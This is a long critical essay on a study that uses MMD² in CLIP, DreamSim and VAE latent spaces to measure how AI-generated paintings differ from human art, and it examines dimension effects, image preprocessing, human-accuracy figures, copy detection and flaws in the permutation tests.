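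The project began with CLIP alone. In *Charting the Parrot's Song*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) pooled the styles and compared 400 images per source. MMD² was 0.1128 between human art and SD, 0.0805 between human art and LD, and 0.1443 between SD and LD. The two generators differed more from each other than either did from the human art.

The 2026 paper also gives two much larger CLIP values, 0.837 for SD and 0.775 for LD. These come from its main analysis, which first reduced each CLIP vector from 1,024 numbers to 64 with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together. The values in the three-space comparison appear to come from the full vectors. If so, the optional UMAP step changed the SD result by a factor of 3.6, while switching from CLIP to DreamSim changed it by a factor of 1.6.

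The reduction also seems to make the scores level off. When two groups of equal size form compact clusters, slightly more than half of all pairs have one member in each cluster. The median heuristic then sets σ to roughly the distance between the clusters, and MMD² comes out around 0.8 however great that distance is. The smooth and grainy images in the eight-image example scored 0.787 for the same reason. Mukherjee and Chang compare the 0.837 with the 0.859 between human Art Nouveau and human ukiyo-e in the same reduced space and conclude that the two gaps are similar in size, but two quite different gaps could both score about 0.8 there.

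### A scale from naive to native

Mukherjee and Chang place the three embeddings on a scale from "AI-naive" to "AI-native". They call CLIP AI-naive because they take its training images to predate the spread of generative AI. DreamSim is in the middle because it learned from generated images but was fitted to human judgements. The VAE is AI-native because Stable Diffusion runs its diffusion process in the VAE's latent space.

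For both generators, average MMD² was lowest in the VAE latent space, higher in DreamSim and highest in CLIP, as the researchers had expected. They expected human and generated images to overlap most in the latent space because a diffusion model that strayed from its usual region there would produce incoherent pictures. In CLIP, they expected generated images to stand out by filling gaps between ideas that human artists have explored. They expected DreamSim to land in the middle because it should damp differences that people ignore.

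That is weaker support than it looks. Three numbers would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the LD result adds little independent confirmation because it uses the same human pictures and the same embeddings. The three spaces also differ in many ways other than their exposure to AI images, and an MMD² of 0.235 in one space does not necessarily indicate a larger difference than 0.047 in another.

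DreamSim's middle position may have a simpler cause. DreamSim combines CLIP and OpenCLIP with DINO, which was trained without text. *SSAFE* (2026) compared frozen encoders on images from more than 28 text-to-image models and on real photographs found with the same prompts. CLIP and other encoders trained with text separated the generated images from the photographs without further training, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 largely did not. If the older DINO behaves like its successors, it might simply be diluting CLIP's signal in DreamSim's score. Running the test separately on each part of the DreamSim vector would show whether this is the cause.

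CLIP has probably also seen generated images during training. Mukherjee and Chang used a version trained on DFN-5B, a filtered collection of image-text pairs from the web, and they don't report how many of its images are generated. Other encoders of this kind have clearly been trained on some. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) matched generated images with candidate phrases. With a Meta version of CLIP from September 2023, "AI generated" ranked first, scoring 0.678 and 0.902 on two collections. With Meta's 2025 successor, it scored 0.828 and 0.924. No phrase clearly ranked first with SigLIP, a similar encoder from March 2023. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2025) also finds that such encoders link synthetic images with words like "AI-generated", and attributes this to their web data.

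Neither finding proves that exposure causes the separation, and *Simplicity Prevails* explicitly avoids a causal claim. But if exposure does make an encoder better at separating generated images from real ones, a large MMD² in CLIP space could be a sign that CLIP has been exposed to generated images, the opposite of what a large distance would seem to suggest.

### Were the latents really native?

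The encoder in the VAE test, sd-vae-ft-mse, belongs to the Stable Diffusion family. It encoded each picture as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which implies an input of 512 by 512 pixels. Neither generator had worked on a grid of that size. The SD images measure 768 by 768 pixels, which corresponds to 96 by 96 cells, and the LD images measure 256 by 256 pixels, or 32 by 32 cells at the same compression.

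Every generated picture had therefore been decoded from its original latents, saved as a JPEG and resized before the test. Encoding finished pictures treats all sources alike, but the test then compares the encoder's representations of them, which are further from the generation process than the word "native" suggests.

Mukherjee and Chang flattened each grid into a list of 16,384 numbers, so the kernel compares pictures cell by cell. Two human landscapes with horizons at different heights therefore lie far apart. Such differences in layout occur within every source and increase the median distance, and with it σ, which reduces the effect of any consistent difference between human and generated pictures. The low VAE values may be due as much to this as to generated pictures resembling human art.

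### Image size, files and prompts

Rammuni Silva and colleagues list the human-made and LD images at 256 by 256 pixels and the SD images at 768 by 768. To reach 512 pixels, the human-made images must double in width and the SD images must shrink by a third. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so the human-made images would tend to look softer than the SD images at the same size.

JPEG compression can leave another trace, because it works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels whose edges sometimes remain visible. These blocks are 16 pixels wide in a JPEG enlarged from 256 to 512 pixels, and about 5 pixels wide in one reduced from 768 to 512. The generated files are JPEGs, but Rammuni Silva and colleagues give no format for the human ones. An embedding that records fine detail could separate human art from SD by such traces without capturing anything about the painting.

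The VAE results fit this suspicion. SD scored 2.6 times as high as LD in the VAE space, compared with 1.4 times in CLIP and DreamSim, which normally shrink every picture to 224 pixels. This is only suggestive, because the generators also differ in other ways. Image size cannot explain everything, because the test separated the human and LD images in all ten styles and all three spaces even though they have the same dimensions.

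The human and generated images still come from different kinds of sources, even when their dimensions match. Rammuni Silva and colleagues point out that most of the human works are scans, while the generated ones were digital from the start and look crisper. They also photographed a laptop screen showing Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and their classifier's prediction for the photograph was very different from its prediction for the original file.

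The prompts may matter even more in CLIP. Mukherjee and Chang describe the generated images as based on the human artworks, but Rammuni Silva and colleagues report a single generic prompt, "A painting in <art style> art style". Nothing in that prompt would make a generator match the mix of portraits, battles and harbours in the human set. If a generator painted perfectly but favoured portraits, its images would still differ from the human works, and a test in a semantic embedding would be especially likely to detect the difference.

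Some images also carry obvious marks. Early trials produced so many picture frames that Rammuni Silva and colleagues told SD, but not LD, to avoid them. Mukherjee and Chang found LD images containing the words "Renaissance Art Style". CLIP is good at recognizing written words, as the apple labelled "iPod" showed.

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) provides a partial check using other collections. It plots the CLIP vectors of human and generated paintings along the two directions in which they vary most, and the groups largely separate. The generated images came from up to 19 models, depending on the collection. The separation persisted after conversion to greyscale, cropping and severe downsampling, so CLIP probably does not depend on image size or the finest detail alone.

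Asperti also questions whether CLIP is responding to meaning. Simple image statistics explained little of the variation along the two directions. Wavelet-based measurements of structure at several scales explained the most, but still left much of it unexplained. Asperti then adjusted the pixels of generated images to move their vectors along the first direction. One image moved from 0.03 to 0.43, a large shift on that plot, although no pixel value changed by more than 4.4 percent of its range and the picture looked almost the same.

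The experiment shows that a large distance in CLIP need not reflect a difference in subject or style, so the high CLIP score is weak evidence that generated pictures are semantically new. It doesn't prove that generated paintings differ from human ones in this invisible way, because optimised changes like these can mislead many networks.

### Does the embedding affect detection?

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the choice of embedding "affects the magnitude of measured distinctiveness but not whether it is detectable". This holds for their three embeddings with 250 images per group. They reason that each permutation test compares the observed distance with chance variation in the same space. This comparison controls false alarms but does not guarantee power, as the eight-image example with the subject-only embedding showed.

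With smaller samples, the choice of embedding would probably matter for real embeddings too. In the reduced CLIP space, six to ten images per source were enough to reject equality in at least 95 percent of trials within each style. Mukherjee and Chang report no such figures for DreamSim or the VAE. In their digit experiment, rejection rates differed widely between embeddings when samples were that small.

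The results of *SSAFE* support the same conclusion. *SSAFE* judged separation from the layout of the vectors rather than with an MMD test, so a test using DINOv2 embeddings might still reject equality with enough images. But a curator with only twenty pictures could easily get a different result with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

### The 58 percent figure

Mukherjee and Chang call their central result a "perceptual paradox" because the test separates the sources easily, while people can tell the images apart with only about 58 percent accuracy. That figure comes from Rammuni Silva and colleagues, who collected 50 responses from participants given 20 minutes to guess the origins of 25 human works and 25 SD images. One generated image fooled 84 percent of participants.

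The abstract of *ArtBrain* gives the accuracy as approximately 58 percent, but the paper's results table gives 53.8 percent overall. The higher figure may be an unweighted average of the scores for the table's nine groups of participants, which are divided by knowledge of human and AI art. That average is 58.3 percent, and it gives one expert, who scored 80 percent, the same weight as 16 beginners, who averaged 51.4 percent.

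Both figures describe decisions about single pictures, whereas the MMD test uses hundreds of pictures to reach one decision about two groups. Suppose a person is right 58 percent of the time on both kinds of picture and labels 250 of each. She will call about 58 percent of the generated pictures "AI" and about 42 percent of the human ones. If her answers are independent, a one-sided test of that difference at the 0.01 level would reject equality about 90 percent of the time. At 53.8 percent accuracy, the test would reject only about 26 percent of the time with 250 pictures of each kind, but almost always with 2,500.

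Weak performance on single pictures is therefore compatible with a clear difference between groups, which explains much of the paradox. Single pictures also contain more evidence than most people use. The classifier that Rammuni Silva and colleagues trained for this task got 98 percent of the same fifty pictures right. Some of that evidence may be in the image files rather than the art.

### Newer generators score higher in CLIP

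Mukherjee and Chang found that MMD² rose from one generation of models to the next, though it should fall if better generators came closer to human art. They added images from three newer models: SDXL, FLUX, and FLUX-Krea (a version of FLUX tuned for artistic quality). They also repeated the comparison with 200 of Monet's *Water Lilies* and 200 imitations from each model.

| Model | Date given | Ten styles pooled | Mean within styles | Monet |
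|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD | December 2021 | 0.078 | 0.16 | 0.181 |
| SD | August 2022 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.375 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 0.126 | 0.24 | 0.396 |
| FLUX | August 2024 | 0.167 | 0.29 | 0.545 |
| FLUX-Krea | July 2025 | 0.169 | 0.30 | 0.501 |

The pooled value more than doubled over five generations, although SD and SDXL scored about the same, and so did FLUX and FLUX-Krea. For Monet, FLUX-Krea scored reliably lower than FLUX, so tuning a model for artistic quality may bring its images closer to a particular painter's work. The date given for SD is that of version 1.4, but Rammuni Silva and colleagues say they used the later version 2.1. This discrepancy does not change the order of the models.

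Mukherjee and Chang attribute the higher values within styles to smaller samples. That cannot be the main reason, because they use the unbiased estimate, whose average barely depends on sample size. A likelier reason is that pooling ten styles spreads out the vectors and increases σ, so the same shift between human and generated images produces a smaller value.

All the values in this table come from CLIP. In the three-space comparison, the first step, from LD to SD, also raised MMD² in DreamSim and the VAE space, but Mukherjee and Chang report no results for the newer models in those two spaces. A rise in CLIP alone could reflect a change of medium. They observe that SDXL and FLUX tend towards photorealism and often produce images closer to a photograph or a 3D render than to a painting. That change should have a strong effect on CLIP embeddings, so a generator that didn't produce a painting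 when asked for one would score higher without being any more original.

### Does a rejection count against copying?

Mukherjee and Chang take their results as evidence that the generators do not mainly reproduce their training data. They argue that if a model only reproduced that data, its outputs would follow the same distribution as the training images, and the test would find no difference.

Mukherjee and Chang had no access to the full training sets, so they compared the outputs with the human works in AI-ArtBench as a proxy. A model that copied its training images exactly would still fail to match those works if the training images had different subjects, came from different scans or included photographs.

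Even with the true training set, a rejection would not rule out copying. A generator that only reproduced the same fifty training paintings would have a very different distribution from the whole training set, yet all of its output would be copies. A failure to reject would not show copying either, because a model could learn the distribution perfectly without ever repeating a training painting.

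Occasional copying has little effect on the score, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. They describe a generator whose outputs are copies drawn from the training distribution with probability ε and new images otherwise. MMD is a distance between averages, so mixing in copies shrinks it in proportion:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q,P)=(1-\varepsilon)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q_{\mathrm{new}},P)$$

If the new images alone scored 0.235 and one output in ten were a copy, the mixture would still score 0.190.

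They therefore searched for copies directly. For each of the 2,500 images from each generator, they found the most similar human work of the same style by CLIP similarity, by LPIPS, and by SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure between two images. They flagged an image if this similarity exceeded 99 percent of the nearest-neighbour similarities among the human works. They expected about 25 flags per generator on each measure by chance.

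SD had no flags on any measure. LD had none on CLIP, one on SSIM and six on LPIPS. Mukherjee and Chang inspected all seven flagged pairs and found different subjects in each. Five of the images flagged by LPIPS were paired with the same religious scene by Correggio and shared its warm colours and soft textures.

Given the search results, near-copies of those human works are unlikely to be common. But the expected count of 25 flags is based on the assumption that generated images lie as close to human works as human works lie to one another. The MMD tests had already shown that the two groups differ, so a low count partly reflects that difference.

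The search also covered only 2,500 human works, which is one in 24 of those in AI-ArtBench and a far smaller share of the generators' training data. If 25 of the SD images had been exact copies of paintings picked at random from AI-ArtBench, the search would have included the original for about one of them.

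## Can the size of a difference be compared across spaces?

For Stable Diffusion, MMD² falls from 0.235 in CLIP to 0.145 in DreamSim and 0.047 in VAE latents. Mukherjee and Chang took this as a sign that human and generated pictures overlap most in the latents. But the vectors also get longer, from 1,024 numbers in CLIP to 1,792 in the standard version of DreamSim and 16,384 in the latents. With the median heuristic, longer vectors tend to give a smaller MMD² even when the two groups are equally distinct, so the fall may have little to do with how much the pictures overlap.

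### The same shift in more dimensions

The effect is easiest to see with Gaussian distributions, because their MMD² has an exact formula. Suppose the vector of a human painting has d entries, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors of generated paintings have the same spread, but their mean is a distance |δ| away.

MMD² needs the average similarity of three kinds of pair. Subtract one vector from another, and each entry of the result z has variance 2. The mean m of z is zero if both paintings come from the same group, and δ (or −δ) if they come from different groups. In either case the average similarity is

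$$\mathbb E\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]=\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}\right)^{d/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\|m\|^2}{2(\sigma^2+2)}\right)$$

Adding the two within-group averages and subtracting twice the between-group average gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}\right)^{d/2}\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2(\sigma^2+2)}\right)\right)$$

Two vectors from the same group have an average squared distance of 2d, so the median heuristic sets σ² near 2d. The factor with the exponent d/2 is then close to e^(−1/2), or 0.61, and for a shift that is small compared with √d the formula reduces to

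$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx 0.30\,\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{d}$$

If the shift is fixed at |δ| = 4, the overlap between the two distributions doesn't depend on d. Someone who knew the direction of the shift could sort single paintings into human and generated with 97.7 percent accuracy in any number of dimensions. But MMD² falls from about 0.073 at d = 64 to about 0.0003 at d = 16,384, because each added coordinate increases the distances between paintings, and therefore σ, without increasing the shift.

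Chance variation shrinks as well, though more slowly. Any part of a pair's similarity that depends on one vector alone cancels in the MMD formula. What remains is about 0.61 × (x·y)/(2d), and the dot product of two independent vectors has a standard deviation of √d, so the similarity of a single pair fluctuates by about 0.30/√d. For two groups of n paintings from the same distribution, averaging over all the pairs leaves MMD² with a standard deviation of about 0.86/(n√d). Dividing the signal by this noise gives

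$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx 0.35\,\frac{n\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt d}$$

With 250 paintings per group, as in the three-space experiment, the numbers are:

| Dimensions | MMD² | Standard deviation under chance | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.073 | 0.00043 | 171 |
| 1,024 | 0.0047 | 0.00011 | 44 |
| 16,384 | 0.0003 | 0.000027 | 11 |

From the top row to the bottom, MMD² falls about 250-fold, but the signal-to-noise ratio falls only about 16-fold. Even in the bottom row, the true MMD² is eleven standard deviations above zero, so a test with 500 relabellings would almost certainly return the minimum p-value of 0.002 for all three rows. Most of the 90 tests in the three-space experiment also returned this minimum.

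The formula is fairly accurate for real embeddings, even though they aren't Gaussian. It predicts that MMD² is about 0.61 times |δ|²/σ². Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured this factor for fifteen pairs of music collections, using the median bandwidth, and found values between 0.64 and 0.67.

### Effective dimension

The entries of a real embedding are correlated and vary by different amounts, so d overstates how many directions matter. A common correction uses the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors:

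$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

The trace, tr Σ, is the total variance. If k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the effective dimension is k. If one direction in a 100-dimensional space has variance 100 and the other 99 each have variance 1, the effective dimension is 3.9.

In the noise formula, the effective dimension, d_eff, replaces d. The signal, however, depends on the direction of the shift. For a shift of s standard deviations along a given direction, MMD² is about 0.30 × s² × that direction's share of the total variance. The average share, with each direction weighted by its variance, is exactly 1/d_eff. A shift along a typical direction therefore gives an MMD² of about 0.30 × s²/d_eff, and a shift along a low-variance direction gives a smaller value.

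If the shift stayed the same and all entries were independent, the difference in vector length alone would reduce MMD² to 0.57 of its CLIP value in DreamSim and to 0.06 in the VAE latents. MMD² actually fell to 0.62 and 0.20 for SD, and to 0.66 and 0.11 for LD. The DreamSim results are close enough to the prediction that vector length could explain the drop without any appeal to human perception, but the match may be a coincidence, since effective dimension can be far below vector length. MMD² fell less in the latents than their length predicts, which is consistent with strong correlations between neighbouring cells.

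Dimension can't fully explain those results. Within one space, it affects the values for both generators in much the same way, so it should roughly cancel when the SD value is divided by the LD value. This ratio was 1.4 in CLIP and 2.6 in the VAE space. Something else, perhaps the image sizes, must have made the ratio differ.

Mukherjee and Chang do not report the effective dimension of any of their spaces, so their results don't show whether the dimensional explanation is right. They could have roughly estimated the effective dimension from the spread of the 500 shuffled MMD² values that each test computed. With 250 images per group, a standard deviation of 0.0006 would correspond to about 33 dimensions, and one of 0.0001 to about 1,200. If CLIP and the VAE latents had similar effective dimensions, the explanation would be much weaker.

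A more direct check would train a simple classifier in each space and compare accuracy on unseen pictures, since accuracy has the same unit in every space. If accuracy were equally high in CLIP and in the latents, the smaller MMD² in the latents would not mean more overlap. If accuracy were lower in the latents, the cause could be more overlap or just too few training pictures for vectors of 16,384 numbers, so the check needs a large collection.

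Another limitation of the Gaussian model is that it keeps |δ| fixed while the space changes, whereas distances in real embeddings have no common unit. A distance of one in CLIP is not comparable to a distance of one in the latents, and the median heuristic only divides each distance by the typical distance in its own space. An MMD² computed this way therefore measures a shift relative to everything else that varies among the pictures, such as layout and colour in the latents.

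### One embedding, two values

A change of dimension can alter MMD² even when the embedding stays the same. For human art against SD, MMD² is 0.837 in one comparison and 0.235 in a later one. Both use the same CLIP model, image collection and median heuristic, and the only apparent difference is the optional UMAP step, which reduces each CLIP vector to 64 numbers. Mukherjee and Chang never state that they dropped UMAP for the later comparison, but the lower value is unlikely to be an error, because it agrees with the within-style value in their study of successive generators.

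UMAP does more than discard coordinates, so this is not a clean test of the Gaussian formula. If most of a generated picture's nearest neighbours in CLIP are also generated, UMAP can turn a modest shift into compact clusters that make scores level off. The published values are consistent with this, since the SD value is 1.44 times the LD value in the full space but only 1.08 times in the reduced space.

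Mukherjee and Chang had reason to think the reduction was harmless. In their digit experiment, they used UMAP to compress vectors of 84 numbers and compared MMD² before and after; at 20 dimensions, the error was negligible. But different digits already formed well-separated groups in that network, so UMAP had little left to separate. They also prove that if no pair's similarity changes by more than ε, MMD² changes by at most 4ε. So if UMAP accounts for the whole gap of 0.60, it changed the similarity of some pairs by at least 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one style.

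The values 0.837 and 0.235 describe the same generator, but a reader who saw them in separate reports might think the second described a different generator, one much closer to human art.

### Known differences as a yardstick

The most intuitive remedy is to compare a generator's MMD² with that of familiar differences measured in the same space. Mukherjee and Chang measured such differences in the reduced CLIP space, using only human paintings. The MMD² was 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism, 0.744 between Baroque and Surrealism, and 0.859 between Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e. In the Gaussian model, if both shifts are small and the bandwidth is the same, dividing a generator's MMD² by one of these values cancels the dimension and leaves the generator's squared shift divided by the squared shift between the styles.

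The lowest value, 0.027, probably reflects a small but real difference between Impressionism and Realism, although they call it a noise floor. With 250 paintings per style, chance alone would typically produce values of only a few thousandths. At the other end, values in the reduced space level off around 0.8, which makes large differences hard to compare. The human-against-SD values for single styles range only from 0.788 for Art Nouveau to 0.876 for Expressionism.

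The distance between human styles, used as the reference, also has to be measured separately in each space, and Mukherjee and Chang don't report it for DreamSim or the VAE latents. Suppose, using invented values, that the distance between Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e were 0.40 in the full CLIP space and 0.05 in the latents. The distance for the SD images would then be 59 percent of the style distance in CLIP and 94 percent in the latents, so the relative difference would be larger in the latents even though the raw distance is larger in CLIP.

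Even a complete set of quotients would need careful interpretation, because the gap between two styles reflects different features in each space. An embedding that responds strongly to style makes the gap between Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e large, so any generator looks close to human art by comparison. In the VAE latents, the same two styles may differ mainly in colour and flatness. Using every pair of styles makes the comparison less dependent on a single pair. Ten styles give 45 pairs, and a curator could report how many of those gaps the generator's distance exceeds. This count does not depend on units, but it is uninformative if the generator's distance exceeds all 45 gaps in every space.

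### Dividing by the distance of real images

The Fréchet distance (FD) has the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the FD between ImageNet's training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs from the same collection. It was 0.04 with one encoder and 56.87 with another, more than a thousand times as large.

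They therefore divide a generator's distance by the distance of the real validation images. With G for the generated images, T for the training photographs, V for the validation photographs and φ for the embedding, the FD ratio is

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\varphi(G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\varphi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\varphi(V,T)}$$

Real validation images score 1 in every space by definition. The average over k embeddings is

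$$\mathrm{FDr}^k(G)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{FDr}_{\varphi_i}(G)$$

Yang and colleagues use six embeddings. Besides CLIP, DINOv2 and Inception-v3, these are SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and ConvNeXt-v2, a modern convolutional network. For RAE-XL, a recent diffusion model, the division changes which space shows the largest gap:

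| Embedding | FD of real validation images | FD of RAE-XL images | FD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.04 | 0.14 | 3.30 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.60 | 2.29 | 3.79 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.68 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| CLIP | 5.60 | 44.13 | 7.87 |
| DINOv2 | 14.19 | 29.92 | 2.11 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 56.87 | 101.72 | 1.79 |

RAE-XL has its largest raw distance in ConvNeXt-v2, but its ratio there is the second lowest of the six, and its largest ratio is in CLIP. The average of the six ratios, FDr⁶, is 3.26, and CLIP accounts for 40 percent of it. Because the largest ratio contributes most to the average, adding or removing one embedding can change the result considerably. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FDr⁶ depends on the embeddings chosen and still relies on FD's Gaussian assumption. They do not offer it as a replacement for human evaluation.

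FD is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means that the generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set as real ones, not twice as far, as the paper claims. The paper also calls this distance perceptual, but taking a ratio doesn't make a space perceptual if it wasn't already.

The curator can't normalize MMD² the same way. Unlike FD, the unbiased estimate of MMD² between two random halves of her human paintings would be zero on average, so dividing by it would give a huge number that could be positive or negative. She needs to divide by a real difference, such as the MMD² between two styles, or by the spread of MMD² values that arise by chance.

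### Units of chance variation

Chen uses that spread to standardise the observed MMD², subtracting the mean of the MMD² values under all possible relabellings and dividing by their standard deviation. Chen's algebra implies that this mean is exactly zero for the unbiased estimate, so the standardised score is the observed MMD² divided by the standard deviation.

For the eight images from earlier, MMD² is 0.787 with the texture-only embedding. Across the 70 divisions, MMD² takes the values 0.787, 0.098 and −0.131, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.176, so the standardised score is 4.5. A score that high would occur about four times in a million if the shuffled values followed a bell curve, but their distribution is far from one, and the actual p-value is 2/70. A standardised score therefore can't replace the p-value.

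The score, too, depends on more than the size of the difference. In the Gaussian example, the score (last column of the table) drops from 171 to 11 even though the overlap between the groups stays the same. It also grows in proportion to the number of images, so twice as many paintings would double it.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski shifted the mean of a sample of real embeddings by a tenth of its radius, the square root of the total variance. The Gaussian formula gives an MMD² of about 0.003 for this shift in any space. They measured the resulting change in KAD, an MMD score for audio that uses a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic, in units of KAD's standard deviation across independent splits of the reference set. With 780 samples per side, the change was 8.6 standard deviations in a space for written music, 17.2 and 18.9 in two audio spaces, and 28.8 in Inception space. Relative to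 the variation between splits, a shift with the same predicted MMD² can therefore produce a change more than three times as large in one space as in another.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also warn that scores based on splits change with the number of duplicates in a collection, so they report their main results as rejection rates. Chen compares scores only when the sample size, embedding, reference set and image preparation are the same. Under these conditions, scores can be used to rank several generators in one space, but not to compare CLIP with VAE latents.

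### The number of images needed

A curator can also ask how many images per group the test needs to reject equality in, say, 95 percent of trials at a significance level of 0.01. This number can be compared across spaces because it always counts images. For the Gaussian example with |δ| = 4, a rough calculation gives 7 images per group in 64 dimensions, 24 in 1,024 and about 90 in 16,384. These figures differ far less than the values of MMD² do, and they show that an unhelpful space could require more images than a small collection contains.

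Within one space, a larger MMD² usually goes with a smaller count. Mukherjee and Chang also tested patent abstracts, with a text embedding. Chemistry and electricity had an MMD² of 0.72 and needed 7 abstracts per group, while chemistry and "human necessities", which covers food and farming, had an MMD² of 0.37 and needed 15.

But even for a strong difference, no space can reach the 0.01 level with fewer than five images per group. With four, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With five, there are 252 ways to divide the images, and the smallest p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Mukherjee and Chang report that SD in the reduced CLIP space needs six images for most styles and seven for the rest, so another space could lower these counts by at most one or two images.

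How the vectors are prepared can also determine how many images are needed. In one check, Mukherjee and Chang used UMAP to reduce the CLIP vectors to between 5 and 32 dimensions, and also tested all 1,024. For SD, every setting reached 95 percent by 17 images per group. The 17 comes from a limit of UMAP, which needs more images than dimensions, so 17 per group (34 in total) is the smallest size that allows 32 dimensions. The full CLIP vectors still needed no more than 17 images per group, even though their MMD² was apparently less than a third of the reduced value.

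Effective dimension does not reliably predict these counts. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski rotated the cloud of vectors about its mean, which leaves the mean and total variance unchanged, and tested for the change with 780 samples per side. The median-bandwidth test detected the rotation in all 20 runs in a music space with an effective dimension of 11.2, by their measure, but in only 4 of 20 in a cut-down Inception space with an effective dimension of 12.8. The curator therefore has to find the count separately for each embedding, by drawing many small groups from a larger collection and testing each pair. In the digit experiments this took 500 trials at each group size, with 500 relabellings in each. A court with only twenty disputed pictures could not do this, because it has no larger collection to draw from.

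## Which differences does each space show, and which does it hide?

A curator usually doesn't know in advance how her two groups of paintings differ, so if CLIP gives a large difference and the VAE latents a small one, she cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the difference themselves. They compare images of 4s with images of 9s, add noise to one group, or scramble part of every image, and then check which spaces show the difference.

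When Mukherjee and Chang tested handwritten digits, raw pixels did as poorly at separating 3s from 5s as at separating 4s from 9s. With six digits on each side, the test rejected in 22 percent of trials with pixels and in every trial with the digit network's vectors. Two 4s in different handwriting can differ in more pixels than a 4 and a 9 in the same hand, and the median heuristic sets the bandwidth by that larger variation. Pixels work almost as well as the network for 1s against 7s, because the ink falls in sufficiently different places.

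### Copies of the same picture

Mukherjee and Chang ran the test of 200 clean digits against noisy copies of the same digits at several noise strengths. They also tried a grid-shaped watermark, and the digit network's p-values for it never fell below 0.85. They measured the strength of an alteration by the ratio of the image's standard deviation to the noise's, so a higher ratio means weaker noise.

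They repeated this in CLIP space with 200 human paintings from each of three styles. These are the p-values for the stronger alterations:

| Alteration and style | Ratio 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, Realism | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.07 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Noise, Renaissance | 0.69 | 0.06 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Noise, Post-Impressionism | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.40 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
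| Watermark, Realism | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Watermark, Renaissance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Watermark, Post-Impressionism | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the measure responds to the creative process but is "invariant to incidental degradation". However, the design favours that conclusion because the permutation test assumes two independent groups, and here every picture appears in both.

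To see what this does, suppose the alteration has no effect at all, so that the second group consists of exact copies. Let k̄ be the average similarity between two *different* pictures. Both within-group averages equal k̄. The average between the groups covers n² pairs, and n of those pair a picture with its own copy, which has similarity 1. So

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=2\bar k-2\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar k+\frac1n\right)=-\frac2n\,(1-\bar k)$$

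With the median heuristic, k̄ is around 0.6, which gives −0.004 for n = 200, the number Mukherjee and Chang report for the digits. All 48 of their values (three digits, two alterations and eight strengths) lie between −0.005 and −0.003. They attribute the negative sign to random variation in the estimate, but random variation would have produced some positive values too.

Exact copies also distort the p-value. They make the two groups as alike as possible, so no shuffle of the labels can give a smaller MMD² than the observed one, and p is exactly 1. In a sound test of two equal distributions, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 6 percent are 0.94 or higher. In the full set of painting results, 31 of 48 are that high.

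If the alteration does have an effect, the expected result is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{clean},\text{altered})-\frac2n\,(s-c)$$

where s is the average similarity of a picture to its own altered copy, and c is its average similarity to the altered copies of other pictures. The second term is a handicap that the real effect must overcome before the test can reject. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, with an effective dimension of ten, exact copies start nearly three standard deviations below zero. Using more pictures doesn't help, because the handicap and the chance variation both shrink in proportion to n.

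In the painting table, CLIP's rejections under strong noise are reliable because they occurred even though comparing copies with their own originals makes the test less likely to reject. We can conclude little from the high p-values under watermarks, because this effect is near its maximum when each copy stays close to its original. A real MMD² of 0.004 would come out as zero. Some of the intermediate p-values, such as 0.06 for Renaissance paintings, might well have been low enough to reject with independent groups.

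For the digits, the MMD² values are more informative than the p-values. Allowing for rounding, MMD² rises by less than 0.002 between the weakest and the strongest noise, and by less than 0.003 for the watermark. These small increases support the claim of robustness, and the network does seem to ignore noise, as it was trained to do. The p-values near 1 are not evidence for that claim.

The curator can easily fix this in two ways. She can add the watermark to a random half of her paintings and compare them with the other half, so that no painting appears twice. Or she can keep the pairs and shuffle only *within* them, tossing a coin to decide which copy of each painting counts as clean. Every shuffle then puts one copy in each group, so the handicap is present in all the shuffled values and cancels out. The second method needs fewer paintings and would usually detect a much smaller effect.

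### What CLIP records about the file

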